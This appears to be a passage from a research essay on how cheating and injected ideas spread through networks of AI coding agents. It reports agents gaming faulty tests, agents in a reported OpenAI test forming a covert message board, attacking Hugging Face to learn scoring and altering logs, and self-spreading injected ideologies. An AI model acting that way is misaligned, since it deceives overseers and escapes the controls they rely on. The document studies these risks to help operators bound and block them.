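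A rival behaviour that made cheating more likely would matter more for safety. In Experiment 13, Vaid showed agents six teammates whose honest code had failed the faulty test. Of these agents, 14% cheated without having seen an example of cheating, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The method for the largest spread assumes that rivals never help the cheating, so its answer could be too low for such agents. To be safe, an operator would have to measure each agent's threshold while showing it the mix of other behaviours most likely to make it cheat. If an agent cheats after seeing only six honest failures, its threshold is zero and it counts as a possible seed.

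Honest work competes better with cheating when it succeeds. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, an agent wrote a final solution after reading four candidates, one of them from an agent that had learned to cheat in training. If an honest candidate had also passed the grader, the final solution almost never contained the cheat. If only the cheat had passed, some models often kept it in the final solution. In Vaid's tasks, no correct solution can pass, so honest work competes poorly by design.

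There is little evidence that reporting spreads by example. Zhang also ran teams of three agents with a shared message board. Apart from ten complaints about a broken tool, all the alerts to humans came from teams that mixed the three models, and none came from teams of three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the mixed teams, Fable tended to raise the alarm. Its teammates usually checked a claim against the code before acting on it, so an alert from one agent didn't simply set off alerts from the others.

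The two rival behaviours, honest work and reporting, also overlap. In some of Vaid's networks, the planted honest agents both submitted correct code and posted warnings. Instructions can also shift agents from one response to another. Fable alerted a human in all 53 runs with Zhang's own instructions, but in only 6 of 28 with a wording that told agents to stop if they found a flawed test. If examples of reporting also encourage honest work, and examples of honest work also encourage reporting, the operator can treat the two as one behaviour and compute the smallest spread with the two-step method.

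### What warnings do

Vaid tested several ways an honest agent might stop others from copying a cheat. The record labelled the cheat as accepted in Experiment 5 but did not label it in Experiments 6 and 10.

| Experiment | What agents saw besides the cheat | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | nothing | 81 of 84 |
| 5 | a note in the record from an agent that had aborted | 78 of 84 |
| 6 | nothing | 54 of 84 |
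| 6 | the cheater's endorsement in the team chat | 53 of 84 |
| 6 | an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 18 of 84 |
| 10 | no warning | 61 of 80 |
| 10 | one warning in the chat | 12 of 80 |
| 10 | two warnings in the chat | 2 of 80 |

The chat warning greatly reduced cheating, while the note in the record had almost no effect. The placement of the message may not fully explain this difference, because the way the record labels the cheat also matters. In Experiment 8, 82% of agents still cheated after a chat warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

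Under the rule of Apt and Markakis, a report can keep an agent from cheating only if the agent, or enough of the peers it reads, adopts a rival behaviour first. That can't have happened here, because each agent saw both the cheat and the warning before it chose, so cheating was already open to it. Either the warning made reporting available too and most agents preferred it, which the model allows, or the warning made cheating itself less attractive, as in the variant of the model where warnings cancel examples.

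The note in Experiment 5 was an example of reporting, so its failure is some evidence against the first explanation. The chat warnings set an example too, but they also named the faulty test and repeated the rule. However, the accepted label could also explain why the note failed.

In Experiment 10, the first warning deterred 49 of the 61 agents that would otherwise have cheated, or about 80%. If the second had deterred 80% of the remaining 12, two or three would still have cheated, and Vaid counted two. The warnings therefore seem to have acted independently. In the experiments described earlier, repeated examples of cheating had less effect than they would have had if each had acted independently. The pattern fits both explanations of how warnings work.

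The explanation doesn't change the largest spread, because that calculation assumes new warnings come too late. It does affect the quick lower bound on the smallest spread, which counts agents that no rival can reach. If warnings actively discourage cheating, they may deter even an agent that could never adopt reporting. The method should then add an agent only if its support from the cheaters already counted, minus the weight of every warning it could receive, is still enough to reach its threshold.

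In the earlier team of 60, 40 colleagues read only what a cheating lead programmer wrote, and the lower bound was 41. If they also read a chat in which a single warning can outweigh the lead's example, the lower bound falls to one.

Warnings also reduced cheating in larger networks of 256 agents, a quarter of which were planted honest agents. After three rounds, cheating reached 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings.

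### An experiment with three options

Most experiments on how behaviour spreads among AI agents give the agents only two options, such as two opinions or two words. Passaro and colleagues note that when there are more conventions, a group can move from one to another by way of a third, which changes how many committed agents are needed to overturn a convention.

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying which actions agents can take. Every agent would see one instance of cheating in the record, and half would also see that a teammate had reported the fault. The report should be a plain example that doesn't repeat the rule. One group could cheat, work honestly or report, a second could cheat or work honestly, and a third could only cheat or wait. Waiting corresponds to staying undecided in the model.

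If a report merely gives agents another option, cheating should fall only in the group that can report. If it also supports honest work, cheating should also fall in the group that can choose between cheating and honest work. If it discourages cheating, cheating should fall in all three groups. Repeating the experiment with an honest solution in place of the report would show whether honest work encourages reporting.

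Many of Vaid's experiments had 84 agents in each condition, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on a difference between two rates near 50%. That sample is large enough to detect an effect the size of the one in Experiment 6, where a warning cut cheating from 64% to 21%.

### Does the order of events matter?

Teams of agents that start out the same can reach very different outcomes. De Marzo and colleagues ran a group of 50 agents 25 times, with 70% of them initially supporting the opinion that the model tended to reject. In some runs nearly all the agents ended up supporting that opinion, and in others nearly all opposed it. Banerjee and Moghaddas found a similar split, but it may be partly due to their random networks and initial believers, which changed from run to run.

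These splits support considering many possible sequences, but they don't isolate the effect of order. De Marzo and colleagues picked the next agent at random, and the agent's answer was also partly random. Either could have changed the outcome of a run.

Such accidents matter less in very large populations. Passaro and colleagues had agents based on GPT-4o choose between "she" and "he". When any agent could meet any other, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 5,000 or more. On a sparse network where each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. In populations that large, the largest and smallest possible spread may hardly ever occur, but most teams of coding agents are small enough for luck to matter.

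Operators often restrict the order anyway. Vaid's teams, for instance, worked in rounds. Vaid recommends that warnings reach a team before the system accepts a cheat. This is sensible, but Experiment 8 varied the label on the cheat, not when the warning arrived.

A direct test would show every agent the same cheat and the same warning, but ask half of them to choose whether to cheat before seeing the warning. If those agents keep their choice when allowed to revise it, a late warning has no effect on them, as the model assumes. If they revise it as often as the others avoid cheating in the first place, the order and the assumption that choices are permanent matter little.

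## Are the network and the first offenders known?

Even with accurate thresholds, the upper bound on the spread can fail if the operator has missed a link between agents or one of the first offenders. An agent that reads another agent's output through an unlisted link, or that cheats without seeing an example, can start a cascade in a part of the network that the calculation treats as safe. Such gaps are easiest to look for in an experiment where the researcher drew the network and planted the first cheater.

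### More cheaters than one seed can explain

Vaid did this in Experiment 14, the source of the 256-agent networks used as examples earlier. Each of the 12 networks had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, which left 191 agents free to choose. The agents worked on a programming problem for five rounds and saw their six neighbours' code from the previous round, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. Some of the networks were triangular grids that wrapped around at the edges, so an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of one another. In the rest, Vaid reshuffled the links at random.

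In the first round after the cheat, only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen it. If there was no other seed, at most 6 of the 191 free agents, about 3%, could have cheated in that round. Vaid reports 11%, or about 21 agents per network, so at least 15 of them must have cheated without a cheating neighbour. The true number is probably higher, because some of the six neighbours may have been planted honest agents, and the others may not have copied the cheat.

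Vaid tested two possible explanations in Experiment 13. Team size made little difference. With an empty record, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. But 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. That rate is more than enough to explain the excess in Experiment 14, where only about 8% of the 185 agents without a cheating neighbour would have had to cheat. The 64 honest agents may have contributed to the excess, because their correct code was bound to fail.

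Over the whole experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At those rates, the 6 agents with a cheating neighbour in the first round and the 185 without one would have produced about 6 cheaters, but there were 21. Spontaneous cheating must have been much more common at the start. An operator who relied on the 2% figure would have expected about four unplanned seeds per network, when there were at least 15.

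The figures given earlier for cheating three rounds later, 30% without warnings and 12% with them, are each based on 764 agents, or four networks of 191. The 30% is midway between the rates for the clustered networks (26%) and the random ones (34%), as we would expect if there were two of each. With so few networks, Vaid had little chance of detecting a real difference between the two shapes.

These later figures don't reveal the missing seeds. On the triangular grid, 60 agents lie within four steps of the planted cheater, so one seed could account for up to 31% of the free agents by the fourth round, and Vaid found 26%. In the random networks, four steps are enough to reach almost everyone. The method for the largest spread wouldn't have revealed the missing seeds either if one example is enough, because it then adds nearly all 191 free agents, well above the observed number. But if the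 operator had believed that every agent needed two examples, the bound would have been one cheater, and the first round would already have exceeded it.

An operator could allow for spontaneous cheating by measuring how often it happens. Experiment 13 had about 160 agents in each condition, so the true rate behind the 14% could be as high as 20%. At that rate, 37 of the 185 agents would cheat on average, and the chance of more than 50 cheating would be below 1%. Adding the six neighbours gives a first-round bound of 56 agents, or 29%. This bound is much looser than 3%, but the observed 11% falls below it. The second round has no useful bound, because 50 cheaters in unknown places, with six neighbours each, could reach every free agent.

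The measured rate may also be wrong for the next task. On a second problem, none of 3,055 submissions from free agents contained a cheat.

### A network that nobody had planned

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. The planned network had no links, so the largest possible spread was the number of seeds.

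However, the agents all installed software from the same internal server, and some discovered they could leave messages there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

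About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack at first, but this quickly rose to over 90% after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Many of the participants may therefore have been seeds for cheating before they read the board, even if they learned about the attack from others. For this reason, it would be a mistake to read the 90% as the rate at which ordinary agents copy a harmful example. Some agents refused to take part after reading the board.

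Some people at OpenAI had seen the message board before July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first message dates from 12 May, when an agent asked others for a missing file, and an internal team noticed activity on the board later that month. OpenAI's technical report adds that staff investigating an alert in late June also came across the board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, which unintentionally erased the messages. The leaders handling the outage did not realise how significant the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages on the new server.

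A map of the network drawn on 7 July would have been out of date within about a day. Erasing the messages removed the examples that agents could copy, but the link between agents with separate tasks remained because they could still write to a place that others could read.

Other cases involved channels outside the developer's systems. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of a public wiki's history that found about 18,000 posts by agents describing themselves as OpenAI systems, with some of the agents exchanging answers. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories.

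It can be hard to establish who read what, even afterwards. Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million entries from the board and 1,300 records of individual agents' work, but most of the records had small gaps, and some agents had also communicated through other services. Logs are the obvious way to measure a network, but in about 7% of the records, agents had made the log show something other than the command they ran. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but the team couldn't rule out subtler ones.

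The first offenders were easier to predict than the channel through which the behaviour spread. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that could do more reasoning also participated more. An operator can list the tasks most likely to produce the first offender, but can't name that offender in advance. Vaid's tasks, which had faulty tests, were all of this kind.

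### Links that agents could use

Shared resources other than OpenAI's server could also connect supposedly separate agents. Wu and colleagues at Tencent examined 14 setups for testing agents, drawing on 15 public code repositories, and ran five practical checks.

In the default setup of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, separate runs shared a local network. Wu and colleagues placed three new markers in one run and read all three from another. The transfer failed when they disabled networking in the receiving run. It also failed in Harbor, a different system, which gives each project its own network. Elsewhere, two attempts at the same task shared a workspace during scoring, and one could overwrite the other's results. In tests that use websites, separate browser sessions sometimes log in to the same accounts. Text left by one run could then reach a later run, so two agents can be linked even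 if they are never active at the same time.

No language model took part in these checks, and the researchers supplied the address of the other run. The audit therefore found links that agents could use, but did not show that any agent would use them. This list of possible links is the right one for an upper bound, but forecasting the likely spread requires observing agents at work to see which links they use.

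Wu and colleagues also tested what happens once unsafe work reaches an agent. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with a permitted and a forbidden action, and ran each once per condition on four model setups. During ordinary tasks, the agents took the forbidden action in 0% to 5% of scenarios. When the researchers inserted a record of unsafe work that stopped just before the forbidden action and told the agent to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same action directly.

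The low rates on ordinary tasks are weak evidence of how often seeds arise, because even none in 20 is compatible with a true rate of 14%. The high rates may overstate the effect of a colleague's message, because the unsafe work came from a model whose refusals had been weakened and was presented to the agent as its own unfinished task. Wu and colleagues note that they tested the links and the agents' susceptibility separately and did not observe an outbreak that spread by itself.

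### Ideas planted from outside

If the danger is an injected instruction, the operator has a better idea of where the spread will start. The instruction must first reach an agent that reads outside material, and Papadopoulos and colleagues observe that only a small fraction of an organisation's agents may do so. Files saved in earlier sessions are also possible entry points, because a planted idea can survive in them.

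Papadopoulos and colleagues compared two networks in their teams of six coding agents. In the first, the agent with the planted idea could message all five others. In the second, it could message only one, which could then pass the idea to the rest. The idea spread much less in the second network, though it sometimes got through. If one message can be enough to persuade an agent, the largest possible spread is all six agents in both networks, so the upper bound doesn't reflect how much the second network limited the spread in practice.

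The restriction also depended on the agent with the planted idea being unable to write to the workspace that all the others shared, a detail an operator might miss. With write access, it could have reached the others despite being limited to messaging one colleague.

Whether an idea spread also depended on the model and the content. An ideology of AI dominance spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 32B or DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. An enthusiasm for protecting whales did spread among Haiku agents. A model's resistance to the harmful ideology is not enough to rule out that it would cheat. In another experiment, Haiku and GPT-5.4 both passed on messages that told agents to carry out specific actions, such as running an installation script from an unknown source. Sonnet resisted these messages as well.

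That experiment used chains of up to ten steps. At each step, an agent carrying the message met a new agent, and the two could talk for ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the agents' working context, so the message could survive only in files. After a small drop at the second step, the messages that requested actions kept spreading at a roughly constant rate.

The message tends to spread if each carrier persuades more than one other agent on average (a reproduction number above one). Agents that had saved the message in their standing instructions persuaded the next agent 55% of the time, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had saved it in another file persuaded the next agent 17% of the time, so they would need about six meetings each. An operator could therefore slow the spread considerably by preventing agents from editing their standing instructions.

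Ideologies often changed as they spread. One message began by promoting American dominance and became advice about the stability of the agents' computer systems, but agents kept passing it on. An operator who searched the files for the original idea would miss the agents carrying the changed version and leave them out of the seeds for the next session.

The most effective defence was a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions. It made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that could overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded the carrier to delete the message as well. If the warning worked equally well in the six-agent team, giving it to the one colleague that connects the planted agent to the rest would reduce the bound from six to one. This assumes that the planted agent has no other route to the rest of the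 team, and there would still be a small chance that the warning failed.

Papadopoulos and colleagues think the present risk is limited. Their messages failed to spread on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, unless combined with a conventional computer virus. On the real site, they found several attempts at spreading, none very successful.

### Counting links and seeds that may not exist

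An operator can get a valid upper bound without knowing the exact network or seeds, by including every link and seed that might be real. Adding a link or seed to the calculation never takes support away from any agent, so it can enlarge the set of possible cheaters but never shrink it. The bound therefore holds even if some of the included links and seeds aren't real.

| Input | What an operator can measure | What the upper bound should include |
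|---|---|---|
| Planned links | the system's settings | all of them |
| Shared servers, files and accounts | who can write to them and who can read them | a link from every writer to every reader |
| Seeds from injected text | which agents read outside material or old files | all of these agents |
| Spontaneous seeds | how often agents cheat on each kind of task | more than the average number, in the worst places |

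A shared server may create a very large number of links, about 1.4 million if 1,200 agents can all read one another's messages. The operator can replace these with 2,400 links by adding one imaginary agent that represents the server. This agent starts to "cheat" as soon as any agent that can write to the server does, and every agent that can read the server reads the imaginary agent. To make room for the new links, the operator halves all the existing weights and thresholds and gives each reader's link from the server a weight of 1/2. No threshold is then above 1/2, so the server alone can make any of its readers cheat. After the operator subtracts the imaginary agent from the final count, the result may be too high if some agents need several examples, but it is never too low.

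How much this caution loosens the upper bound depends on how much the agents share. Suppose 1,000 agents run on 50 machines, with 20 on each, and one example is enough to make any of them cheat. If each has an independent 1% chance of cheating spontaneously, the chance of more than 18 seeds is below 1%. With no links between agents, the bound is 18 agents. If agents on the same machine can reach one another, it is 18 × 20 = 360 agents. If a server connects all the machines, it is all 1,000.

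It is risky to assume that agents start misbehaving independently. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment could make many agents misbehave at once, even if none of them reads another's work. Impossible tasks could have the same effect. Suppose 22% of the 1,000 agents have tasks that no model has ever solved, the same share as in ExploitGym, and the operator treats all 220 as possible seeds. If they are scattered at random, nearly every machine will have at least one, and the bound is close to 1,000. If the operator puts them together on 11 machines and blocks links between machines, the bound falls to 220. Each unexpected seed on another machine adds at most 20.

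For a lower bound on the smallest spread, the operator should instead count only confirmed seeds and links when working out which agents must cheat, but include every suspected link when working out which agents an honest example could reach. This is because an overlooked link may bring an honest example to an agent that would otherwise have only a cheater to copy. Doubtful links therefore widen the gap between the two bounds.

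None of this helps with a channel that nobody suspects. To allow for one, the operator would have to assume that every agent can reach every other, and the bound would usually be the whole team. Blocking communication is a better use of effort than trying to list every way agents might communicate, as long as someone keeps testing the block. OpenAI had tested its isolation before the July incident, but the agents still got around it through weaknesses nobody had known about.
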